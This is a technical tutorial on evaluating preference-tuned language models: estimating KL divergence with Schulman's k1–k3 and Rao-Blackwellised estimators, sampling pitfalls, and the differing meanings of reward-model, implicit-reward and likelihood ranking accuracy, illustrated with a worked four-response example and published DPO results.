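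$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)}, \qquad y_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i)$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true KL, but any single estimate can be far off. Suppose we sample ten responses from the β = 1 model and get one A, two Bs, four Cs and three Ds. The log-ratios for A, B, C and D are −1.344, −0.344, 0.656 and 1.656, so the average over the ten responses is 0.556 nats, while the true KL is 0.461. The standard deviation of a single log-ratio is 0.943, so the standard error with ten responses is 0.943/√10, or 0.30.

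The estimate can be negative, although a KL divergence never is. The β = 2 model gives A or B 56% of the time, and both have negative log-ratios. Its KL divergence is 0.113 nats, and an estimate from ten responses has a standard error of 0.153 nats, so negative estimates are common.

### Schulman's three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a widely used blog post, looked for quantities with less noise that need nothing beyond the two probabilities. Write $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$ for a response sampled from the trained model. The three estimators are

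$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

and each is averaged over the sampled responses. For response A and the β = 2 model, $r$ is 0.40/0.229, or 1.745. This gives −0.557 for $k_1$, 0.155 for $k_2$ and 0.188 for $k_3$.

The first, $k_1$, is the log-ratio from the basic procedure, so it is unbiased and can be negative.

$k_2$ is never negative, because it is a square, but it is biased. Schulman explains that the average of $k_2$ is itself a measure of divergence, and that it matches the KL up to second order as the two distributions approach each other. The bias is therefore small when the two models are close and larger when they are further apart.

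$k_3$ is both unbiased and never negative. The average of $r$ over the trained model's responses is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = 1$$

so $r - 1$ averages zero, and adding it to $k_1$ leaves the mean unchanged. The sum can't be negative because $\log r$ never exceeds $r - 1$. Statisticians call such an added term a control variate. It reduces noise if it tends to be high when the original estimate is low, and this one does, since a response with a large $r$ has a low $k_1$.

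The results for the example are below. The standard deviations are for a single response.

| | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True KL, and mean of $k_1$ and $k_3$ | 0.113 | 0.461 | 1.456 |
| Mean of $k_2$ | 0.124 | 0.551 | 2.005 |
| Standard deviation of $k_1$ | 0.485 | 0.943 | 1.37 |
| Standard deviation of $k_2$ | 0.136 | 0.541 | 1.44 |
| Standard deviation of $k_3$ | 0.109 | 0.469 | 3.15 |

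At β = 2, $k_3$ needs far fewer samples than $k_1$. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true KL takes about 1,840 responses with $k_1$ and 93 with $k_3$. At β = 0.5, the same relative precision takes fewer responses with $k_1$ (89) than with $k_3$ (467). The bias of $k_2$ grows from 10% at β = 2 to 38% at β = 0.5, and more sampling does not remove it.

### Why the variance of k3 can explode

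Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with equal variance. At a KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_3$. At a KL of 0.5, it was 2 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.7 times for $k_3$, while $k_2$ had a bias of 25% of the true value. He concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better than $k_2$.

For these normal distributions, $k_3$ has lower variance than $k_1$ only when the KL is below about 0.63 nats, which is slightly above its value in the second test. At a KL of $K$, the variance of $k_1$ is $2K$ and the variance of $k_3$ is $e^{2K} - 1 - 2K$. At 2 nats the standard deviations are 2.0 for $k_1$ and 7.0 for $k_3$, and at 5 nats they are 3.2 and 148.

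The trouble comes from responses that the starting model gives fairly often but the trained model almost never gives, because their $r$ is very large. In the example at β = 0.5, the trained model gives A only 1.2% of the time and the starting model gives it 40% of the time, so $r$ is 34 and $k_3$ is 29.5. A accounts for almost a quarter of the mean of $k_3$. A batch of 50 responses has a 55% chance of containing no A, and $k_3$ then averages around 1.12 instead of 1.456. A single A raises the average to about 1.7. An evaluator who drew several batches without an A would see consistent estimates and have no reason to suspect that they were all too low.

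Amini and colleagues prove a result that shows exactly when this happens. The covariance between $k_1$ and $r - 1$ is minus the sum of the reverse and forward KL. It follows that $k_3$ has a lower variance than $k_1$ only if

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) < 2\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

At β = 2 the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.44. At β = 0.5 they are 14.4 and 6.4.

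One can also scale the control variate by a constant α, which gives the estimator $k_1 + \alpha(r - 1)$. This is unbiased for any fixed α, and the best α is the sum of the two KLs divided by the variance of $r$. In the example, the best α is 1.02 at β = 2, so $k_3$, which sets α to 1, is nearly optimal. At β = 0.5 the best α is 0.22, which lowers the standard deviation from 1.37 for $k_1$ to 1.09. However, α has to come from a pilot sample, and the variance of $r$ is hard to estimate in the cases where tuning α matters.

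#### Whole responses and tokens

Everything so far applies $k_3$ to the probability of a whole response, but training software usually applies it to each token. According to *SeRL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with little data, GRPO puts token-level $k_3$ in the loss, whereas RLOO and Reinforce++ put $k_1$ in the reward. A KL curve from a GRPO run may therefore be an average of token-level $k_3$.

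Summing $k_3$ over the tokens of a response is also unbiased, because $r$ averages 1 at every position. Its noise differs from that of the whole-response estimate, where $r$ is the product of the ratios at every token and can become extremely large over several hundred tokens. The token-level sum never multiplies these ratios together.

In the two-token version of the example, where the first token separates A and B from C and D, the token-level sum has a standard deviation of 0.043 at β = 2, compared with 0.109 for whole-response $k_3$. At β = 0.5 its standard deviation is 1.34, about the same as that of $k_1$, compared with 3.15 for whole-response $k_3$. A token whose probability fell close to zero in training can still produce a huge value, but huge values are no longer likely just because a response is long.

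*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that $k_3$ gives biased gradients when used as a penalty during training, whether it is part of the reward or the loss. This bias doesn't affect its use for measurement.

#### How many responses to sample

The normal distributions also give a rule for planning, which is that the standard deviation of $k_1$ for one response is about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The log-ratio of a long response is a sum of many token terms, so it is often roughly normal. If it is, the variance of $k_1$ must be twice the KL because $r$ averages 1. The rule is roughly right even for the four-response example, where it gives standard deviations of 0.48, 0.96 and 1.71 against true values of 0.485, 0.943 and 1.37.

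At a KL of 8 nats, the standard deviation would be about 4 nats, so plain $k_1$ with 400 responses would have a standard error of 0.2 nats, which is small relative to the KL. At a KL of 0.02 nats, the same 400 responses would give a standard error of 0.01 nats, half the true value, so a lower-variance estimator is worth using. The rule leaves out differences in KL between prompts, which add to the error. With several responses per prompt, evaluators need the same clustered standard error as for win-rates.

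### Exact sums at each token

At every position, each model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The basic estimator, $k_1$, uses only the probability of the sampled token, whereas Amini and colleagues use the probabilities of all the tokens.

Start from $k_1$ as a sum over tokens. The term at position $t$ depends on the prefix $y_{<t}$ and on the sampled token $y_t$. Keep the prefix, but replace the term with its average over every token that the trained model could have produced next:

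$$\mathrm{KL}_t(y_{<t}) = \sum_{v}\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, including the marker that ends the response. This is the exact KL between the two next-token distributions after that prefix. Adding it up along each sampled response and averaging over $n$ responses gives the estimator:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{RB}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\mathrm{KL}_t(y_{i,<t})$$

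Rao-Blackwellisation, named after the statisticians C. R. Rao and David Blackwell, replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the randomness. The mean stays the same because averaging over the next token and then over prefixes is the same as averaging over both at once. The estimate can't be negative because each term is a KL divergence.

In the two-token example at β = 1, the first token always contributes 0.350 nats. The second contributes 0.115 if the first token led to A or B, and 0.109 if it led to C or D. The estimate from a single response is therefore either 0.465 or 0.459, with a standard deviation of 0.003, compared with 0.943 for $k_1$. At β = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.035, compared with 1.37 for $k_1$. The reduction is much smaller for real responses, because their prefixes depend on hundreds of sampled tokens and the estimator doesn't average over those.

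#### The test on film reviews

Amini and colleagues started with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it with DPO to write positive reviews, using a sentiment classifier to pick the preferred response in each pair. To test the estimators, they took the first two to eight tokens of 512 other reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each from the trained model. They computed each estimator with 1, 5 or 10 samples per prompt, and repeated this until they had used all the samples.

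| | Mean (nats) | Spread, 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| $k_1$ with the best α | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| $k_3$ on whole responses | 6.28 | 2.54 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The row labels in one version of their results table suggest that the 6.28 is for the best α, but the text attributes the bias and high variance to α = 1, which is $k_3$.

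A standard deviation of 0.16 nats is too small for a single response when the KL is 6.76 nats, but it makes sense if each repetition averages one response from each of the 512 prompts. Multiplying by √512 then gives about 3.6 nats for one response, close to the 3.7 from the $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ rule. The same calculation gives 2.5 nats for the Rao-Blackwellised estimator. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) repeated the experiment with its own sentiment-tuned model and found a single-sample standard deviation of 2.05 nats for this estimator, which supports the interpretation that each repetition averages 512 responses.

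Going from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, so the new estimator needs about half as many responses for the same precision. This reduction is useful, but plain $k_1$ already had a standard error of only about 2% of the KL with 512 prompts and one response each.

The result for $k_3$ is more surprising because $k_3$ is unbiased in theory. Amini and colleagues attribute the result to numerical instability in computing $r$. They also report that the variance came from negative reviews that had been likely before training, and was worst for prompts with a neutral or negative opening. The missing rare responses described above could also explain the low mean. On the same samples, $k_3$ and $k_1$ differ by the average of $r - 1$. A difference of −0.48 means that $r$ averaged about 0.52 instead of 1, as it would if the samples had missed responses that carried about half of the starting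 model's probability. A sample of 4,000 responses per prompt can easily miss such responses when the two models are nearly 7 nats apart.

This is evidence against using $k_3$ on whole responses when the KL is large, but it doesn't establish how well token-level $k_3$ would have worked on the same reviews.

#### A flaw in the guarantee

Amini and colleagues' estimator can have a higher variance than $k_1$, although they also claim to prove that it never does. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* gives a counterexample in which $k_1$ is constant and so has zero variance.

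One such case is the model from the previous section that never answers A and gives B, C and D in their old proportions. Its $k_1$ is 0.511 for every response it gives, so one sample gives the KL exactly. In the two-token version, the Rao-Blackwellised estimate is 0.828 if the first token leads to B and 0.066 if it leads to C or D. Its mean is still 0.511, but its standard deviation is 0.376.

Averaging over the next token reduces the variance of each term. But the terms of $k_1$ can offset each other, as when a low value at one token is followed by a high one at the next, and averaging can remove this offset. The 2026 paper therefore uses the difference between the two estimators as another control variate, with a fitted coefficient. A coefficient of 1 gives the estimator of Amini and colleagues. The fitted coefficient lowered the single-sample standard deviation from 2.05 to 1.90 nats.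 The Rao-Blackwellised estimator remains a good default, since cases like the counterexample are contrived and variance fell in both experiments.

#### The cost of the exact sum

The extra arithmetic is small because the models compute the full next-token distributions anyway. Memory can be a larger problem. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and four bytes per number, the distributions for one 1,000-token response take 512 megabytes for each model. An evaluation can compute the sum at each position and then discard the distributions, but training has to keep much more in memory.

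Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) introduce TIKE in *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*. The method reduces memory use by summing over only the $k$ most probable tokens, which usually hold most of the probability. They report that its estimates stay close to the exact Rao-Blackwellised estimate, with almost no variance.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on how much probability the omitted tokens have. If each response in the example is a single token, the two most probable tokens under the β = 1 model are C and D. Their terms add up to 0.687 nats, above the true KL of 0.461, because the omitted terms for A and B are negative. Merging A and B into one category and adding its term gives 0.421. An evaluator who wants to avoid overestimating the KL may prefer the merged version, because merging tokens can lower a KL but never raise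 it.

### Sampling from a different distribution

All of these estimators assume that the responses come from the distribution whose probabilities go into the formula. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, its token-level $k_3$ function is unbiased only under this condition. If the tokens come from any other source, the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

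The simplest mistake is to use responses from the starting model instead of the trained model. For β = 1, $k_1$ then averages −0.444 nats, which is minus the forward KL, so a clearly negative average over a large sample is a sign of this mistake. The mistake is harder to notice with $k_3$, which averages 0.697 on the same responses. That value is plausible but matches neither the reverse KL of 0.461 nor the forward KL of 0.444. Averaging the log-ratios from DPO training and reporting the result as a KL causes the same problem, because those log-ratios are for stored responses that the trained model may rarely give.

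Slightly outdated samples are common in reinforcement learning, where one copy of the model generates responses while another is being updated. Amini and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each response's log-ratio by an importance weight, which is the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. This makes the estimate correct on average but noisier. When the starting model's responses are used this way to estimate the β = 1 model's KL, the standard deviation for one response is 1.99, about twice that of $k_1$ on the β = 1 model's own responses. For long responses, the weight is a product over many tokens, and *A Comedy of Estimators* warns of high variance. For an evaluation, it is simpler to generate new responses from the final checkpoint.

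#### Temperature and top-p

Sampling settings change the distribution too. Suppose an evaluator samples from the β = 1 model at temperature 0.5 but scores the responses with temperature-1 probabilities. The average log-ratio is 0.605 nats. This matches none of the KL divergences between the two models, which are 0.461 nats if both use temperature 1, 1.326 if both use temperature 0.5, and 0.657 if only the trained model uses temperature 0.5.

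Top-p sampling has a similar effect. It samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. With $p$ at 0.8 and single-token responses, the β = 1 model never answers A. When its responses are scored with the full probabilities, $k_1$ averages 0.672, which is too high, and $k_3$ averages 0.342, which is too low. The correct value is 0.461.

The errors build up over a long response. If top-p keeps 95% of the probability at every token, a 200-token response is about $e^{10}$ times as likely under top-p sampling as under the full model. The KL of what users receive is then about 10 nats higher than the average log-ratio from full-model scores. Applying top-p to both models' scores doesn't help much, because the starting model may exclude tokens that the trained model uses. In the example, the starting model at $p = 0.8$ never answers D, so the KL is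 infinite.

Evaluators should therefore measure KL at temperature 1 without top-p, even if users will get responses under other settings.

Averaging $r$ is a quick way to check the samples. The average should be close to 1, and in the top-p example it is 0.67. The check works best when the models are close. At a large KL, as in the film reviews, the average can fall well below 1 even when the samples are correct. A gap between $k_1$ and $k_3$ larger than their standard errors is also a warning sign, but it is the same check, because $k_3 - k_1 = r - 1$.

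#### A ratio the wrong way up

Papers use different letters for the two models, so it is easy to invert $r$. The formulas printed in *SeRL* put the trained model's probability in the numerator. On the trained model's own responses, the inverted $k_1$ averages −0.461 in the β = 1 example, and the wrong sign is easy to spot. The inverted $k_3$ averages 0.858 in that example, and at β = 0.5 it averages 5.08 instead of 1.456. Because the inverted $k_3$ is always positive, only comparing it with $k_1$ would reveal the error.

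### Cut-off responses and length

Evaluations usually limit the number of tokens in a response, which cuts some responses off before they finish. Summing the log-ratios up to the cut-off estimates the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over truncated responses. This KL is never larger than the KL over full responses. In the two-token example at β = 1, stopping after the first token gives 0.350 nats instead of 0.461.

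Discarding unfinished responses can be much worse. If D is the only response that exceeds the limit, the remaining responses have an average log-ratio of just 0.037 nats. Training often makes answers longer, so the discarded responses may be the ones that changed most. Evaluators should raise the limit until few responses reach it, and report the share that still reach it.

The marker that ends a response counts as a token and belongs in the sum. Suppose that, at the end of a complete answer, the trained model stops 90% of the time and the starting model stops 10% of the time. The end marker then adds log 9, or 2.2 nats, to the log-ratio of each response that stops there. Code that strips end markers before scoring would miss this change. Prompt tokens should stay out of the sum, since neither model generated them.

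Dividing each response's log-ratio by its length causes a subtler error. Suppose A and B are 10 tokens long and C and D are 100. At β = 1, the average of the length-normalised log-ratios is −0.016 nats per token, even with unlimited samples. The average is negative because the division shrinks the long responses' positive log-ratios by a factor of 100, but the short responses' negative log-ratios by only 10. Dividing the total KL by the average length, 68 tokens, gives 0.0068 nats per token, which at least has the right sign, since KL divergence cannot be negative. It is safer to report the total KL per response alongside the average length.

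### Different software for sampling and scoring

Developers often generate responses with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. The two programs can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical model parameters, because they round numbers and order calculations differently.

The differences are tiny for one token, but they add up over a response. An evaluator might take the trained model's log-probabilities from the sampling program and the starting model's from the training program. If the sampling program's log-probabilities average 0.001 nats per token higher than the training program's for the same model, this adds 0.5 nats to the KL estimate over 500 tokens, more than the entire KL of the β = 1 model. Scoring the responses again under both models with the same program and precision removes this error, but the responses still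 come from the sampling program's slightly different distribution. The evaluator can measure that difference by averaging the trained model's log-probability under the sampling program minus its log-probability under the training program over the sampled responses. This average is $k_1$ for the divergence between the two versions of the trained model.

Running the whole pipeline with the starting model in place of the trained one is a useful test, because the correct KL is zero. If the pipeline mixes programs, the result shows how much of any later measurement could come from the software alone.

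## Preference accuracy and its three meanings

Preference accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the response someone has marked as better gets the higher score. It can be computed from stored pairs, whereas win-rate and KL divergence need fresh responses from the trained model. Papers use three different scores and often call each result "accuracy", although the figures can differ widely for the same model and the same pairs.

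### Three scores for the same pair

Reward-model accuracy uses the reward $r$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{RM}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)\big\}\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This accuracy evaluates the training signal. The formula does not include the trained model, so developers can compute the accuracy before reinforcement learning begins.

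Implicit-reward accuracy uses the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{implicit}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\left\{\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} > \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right\}\right]$$

One kind of preference accuracy is how often training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other one. For a model trained with DPO, this is the accuracy of the reward model that DPO trains implicitly. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, uses it to rank DPO models on the same leaderboard as ordinary reward models.

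Likelihood ranking accuracy uses the trained model's probability alone:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{likelihood}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\pi(y_w \mid x) > \pi(y_l \mid x)\big\}\Big]$$

Ranking accuracy measures how often the trained model is more likely to give the preferred response than the other one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider it more important in practice than implicit-reward accuracy, because users get samples from the trained model, not from a ratio of two models. However, they don't recommend it as a measure of quality.

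A model can answer well most of the time and still rank pairs of responses wrongly. Suppose it can phrase a good answer in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.06%, and gives one bad stock reply 1% of the time. It answers well 60% of the time, yet every pair comparing a good phrasing with the stock reply counts as an error, because the stock reply is more probable than any single good phrasing.

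### The accuracies of the four-response example

Each test pair consists of two responses drawn from the starting model, with identical draws discarded and the response with the higher gold reward labeled as preferred. A and B then make up 0.40 × 0.35 / 0.3375, or 41.5%, of the pairs, where 0.3375 is the sum over all six possible pairs of the product of the two responses' probabilities. The last four columns show how the starting model and the three trained models rank each pair by likelihood.

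| Preferred, other | Share of pairs | Reward model | Starting model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A | 41.5% | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| C, A | 23.7% | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| C, B | 20.7% | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| A, D | 5.9% | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| B, D | 5.2% | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |
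| C, D | 3.0% | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | | 86% | 14% | 79% | 89% | 86% |

The reward model is wrong only on pairs that include D, which are rare. Implicit-reward accuracy is also 86% at every β, because the log-ratio at the optimum equals $r/\beta - \log Z$. This puts the responses in the same order as the reward, and changing β only rescales the gaps between them. If a model hasn't reached the optimum, its implicit rewards may order the responses differently. For the starting model, every log-ratio is zero, so every pair is a tie.

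The likelihood figures depend on both the reward and the starting model's probabilities. The starting model scores only 14% because its most common response, A, is worse than B and C. At β = 1 the accuracy is 89%, higher than the reward model's accuracy, because the starting model gives D a low enough probability to keep it below C. As β falls further, the ranking by likelihood eventually matches the reward model's ranking, including its errors.

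None of these figures would alarm a developer, although the β = 0.5 model gives D 59% of the time. On pairs drawn from the trained models, the reward model's accuracy falls from 86% on the starting model's pairs to 69% at β = 2, 46% at β = 1 and 11% at β = 0.5. The reward model is the same throughout, but 70% of the pairs at β = 0.5 consist of C and D, which it orders wrongly.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

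Gold labels exist only in experiments. If each label comes from one person and people disagree, even a perfect reward model will miss some of the labels. Let α be the share of people who prefer one response of a pair to the other. The best possible prediction is the majority's choice, so the highest expected accuracy is

$$\text{ceiling} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)\big]$$

If people chose by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to gold rewards, they would prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to A 88% of the time and C to D 95% of the time. Averaged over the pairs in the table, a perfect reward model would match their choices 78.1% of the time, which is the ceiling, and the flawed reward model would match them 68.7% of the time. This gap of 9 points is smaller than the 14-point gap against gold labels because some of the noisy human labels agree with the flawed model's mistakes.

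Most preference datasets don't allow this calculation because, as Chen and colleagues note, nearly all of them either have one rater per pair or publish only the majority's choice, so α is unknown. The rate at which two annotators agree still limits what the ceiling can be. Two people who choose independently agree on a pair with probability $\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$. Awuni and colleagues' annotators agreed on 66.5% of pairs. If the majority were the same size on every pair, that rate would imply a ceiling of 78.7%. If people were unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling would be 66.5%. Every other pattern gives a figure between these two, provided that the annotators are typical of the people who label the data and that no verdict is a tie.

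A reward model with 72% accuracy could therefore be close to perfect on one dataset and mediocre on another. A score well above the ceiling suggests that the test pairs leaked into the training data. Taking the majority vote of several raters brings the labels closer to the gold order. For B and A, a single rater picks B 73% of the time, and a majority of three picks it 82% of the time.

Close pairs are also harder to learn. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compared learning from a set of scores with learning from evenly spaced scores that kept the responses in the same order. Even spacing gave substantially higher accuracy, especially with little data, and helped most on the pairs that had been closest together. The same reward model can therefore have different accuracies on two test sets because one contains more close pairs.

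### Response length

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. If each token lowers the log-probability by 1 nat on average, 50 extra tokens lower it by 50 nats, which can easily outweigh any difference in quality. People often prefer the longer response, and when that response has the lower probability, the pair counts as an error in likelihood ranking accuracy.

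Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens removes most of this effect, but it also changes what the accuracy measures. If A and B have 10 tokens and C and D have 100, the division raises the starting model's likelihood ranking accuracy from 14% to 47%, though the model is unchanged. Chen and colleagues report both versions but warn that the length-normalised one may mean little in practice, since nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised likelihoods.

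Response length affects implicit-reward accuracy less, because subtracting the starting model's log-probability for the same tokens cancels much of the drop in log-probability that comes with length. The measure can still favour longer responses if training made them more likely.

A reward model's accuracy can mislead because it depends on the mix of pairs in the test set. The reward model from *Investigating on RLHF methodology* did far better when the better summary was longer. It would score 57% on a test set with 60% of such pairs and 68% on one with 90%. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter would reveal the bias.

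### How well tuned models rank responses

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured the likelihood ranking accuracy of well-known tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, on 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets. Most of the accuracies were below 60%, while guessing would usually give 50%. The starting models also had low accuracy. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses barely helped, which is unsurprising because such training contains no information about the rejected ones.

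#### What perfect training would achieve

A low accuracy may come from the objective instead of from poor optimisation, since the objective deliberately holds the model near its starting point. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a model that optimised the objective perfectly. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the training data contain the true share of people α who prefer $y_w$, then the optimum of both RLHF and DPO satisfies

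$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this ratio is above 1. In the four-response example, people would choose C over B 73% of the time, or odds of 2.72 to 1. The starting model gives C 0.571 times as often as B. At β = 2 the ratio is 0.571 × √2.72, or 0.94. Even perfect training on true preferences therefore leaves the pair in the wrong order, and the idealised accuracy is 79%. At β = 1 the ratio is 1.55 and the idealised accuracy is 100%.

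For real models, the calculation used a range of β values and AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several raters per pair. The idealised figures below are medians over the β values.

| | Measured, length-normalised | Idealised | Measured, plain | Idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

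The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. They probably overstate the failure of training, because the idealised model learned from the test pairs, whereas the real models learned from other data. The next experiment avoids this problem by using training pairs.

#### Why DPO seldom reorders a pair

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using three random seeds for each model, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. The loss fell steadily. But when validation loss reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ordered wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the gap in pairs already ordered correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after overfitting had begun.

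Their theorem explains how the loss can fall so far without changing the order. Let

$$c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

which is positive if the starting model has the pair in the wrong order. The DPO loss for the pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + \beta c\right)$$

The trained model has the right order when the log-ratio in this formula is at least zero. The loss falls as that log-ratio rises, so the order is right exactly when

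$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

At the start of training, the DPO loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the reference model favors the rejected response by $c$ = 10 nats and β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.313 before the trained model ranks the chosen response higher. If $c$ = 50 nats, which a moderate difference in length can produce, the loss has to fall to 0.0067. The pair counts as correct for implicit-reward accuracy as soon as the loss drops below 0.693. A DPO run can therefore report high implicit-reward accuracy while likelihood ranking accuracy barely changes.

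The pairs that were hard to reorder were longer than the easy ones, as expected from the formula. The easy pairs also tended to have less ambiguous labels.

#### Ranking accuracy and win-rate during training

Chen and colleagues then compared likelihood ranking accuracy with win-rate for Pythia 2.8B. A GPT-4 judge assessed 500 responses to training prompts at each of several checkpoints. In a second experiment, they trained models with variants of DPO that scaled the starting model's part of the loss by factors from 0 to 2.

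Accuracy and win-rate rose together while the model's parameters were close to those of the starting model. As the parameters moved further away, accuracy kept rising but win-rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. The two measures rose together for longer when the starting model had more influence on the loss. The experiments measured distance between parameters, so they don't show the KL divergence at which the relationship reverses. With 500 comparisons, a win-rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so small changes between checkpoints are weak evidence of a real difference, but the broad pattern appeared in both experiments.

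The four-response example shows a similar reversal. Lowering β from 2 to 1 raises likelihood ranking accuracy from 79% to 89% but reduces the gold win-rate from 54.8% to 53.5%. The stored pairs come from the starting model and seldom include D, so D has little effect on the accuracy even as the trained model produces it more often.

In a more extreme case, training can move probability to a response that is absent from the data. Zhang and Ranganath construct an example with two acceptable responses in the data and a much worse one outside it. The DPO loss improves because the trained model separates the two acceptable responses correctly, but the model mostly gives the much worse response.

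#### Work since 2024

DPO puts the most weight on pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly. *FocalPO* (2025) instead concentrates on pairs already in the right order, on the grounds that DPO cannot correct the others. This may improve a model's responses, but it is not meant to raise likelihood ranking accuracy on the hard pairs.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) questions whether DPO and RLHF aim for the same ranking. RLHF's optimum may leave the rejected response more probable, as with B and C at β = 2. The DPO loss, however, always falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so training pushes towards an unlimited gap. This is consistent with the formula for the shared optimum, which assumes that the data contain the true share of people who prefer each response. With 73% of labels for C and 27% for B, the DPO loss has its minimum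 at RLHF's optimum. With a single label for C, it has no minimum and the two methods diverge, and single labels are the norm.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still cites modest gains in preference accuracy as a sign of a persistent gap, and considers the starting model one possible cause. It analyses another possible cause, which is that people's preferences may not correspond to differences between scores, as when preferences are circular. In that case, no setting of β would let an implicit reward reproduce every preference.

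### Does reward-model accuracy predict a better trained model?

Developers use reward-model accuracy to choose a reward model without training a language model against each candidate. This works only if more accurate reward models lead to better language models.

A reward model's preference accuracy is a better guide to how well it will work in best-of-n sampling than in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the sampled responses. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, and it moves the language model towards responses that the test pairs may not contain.

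Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested both uses in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of gold and proxy rewards. They optimised the same language model against each reward model, by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair, they measured the gain in gold reward from optimising against the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimising against the gold reward itself.

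The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different results. These correlations may be higher than they would be for public reward models, because all ten reward models had the same architecture and data and differed mainly in random label noise, while public ones differ in many other ways.

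Wen, Lou and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would predict if a proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. In that case, a fixed share $d$ of any rise in the proxy reward is real. They solved the relationship numerically, but it has a simple closed form:

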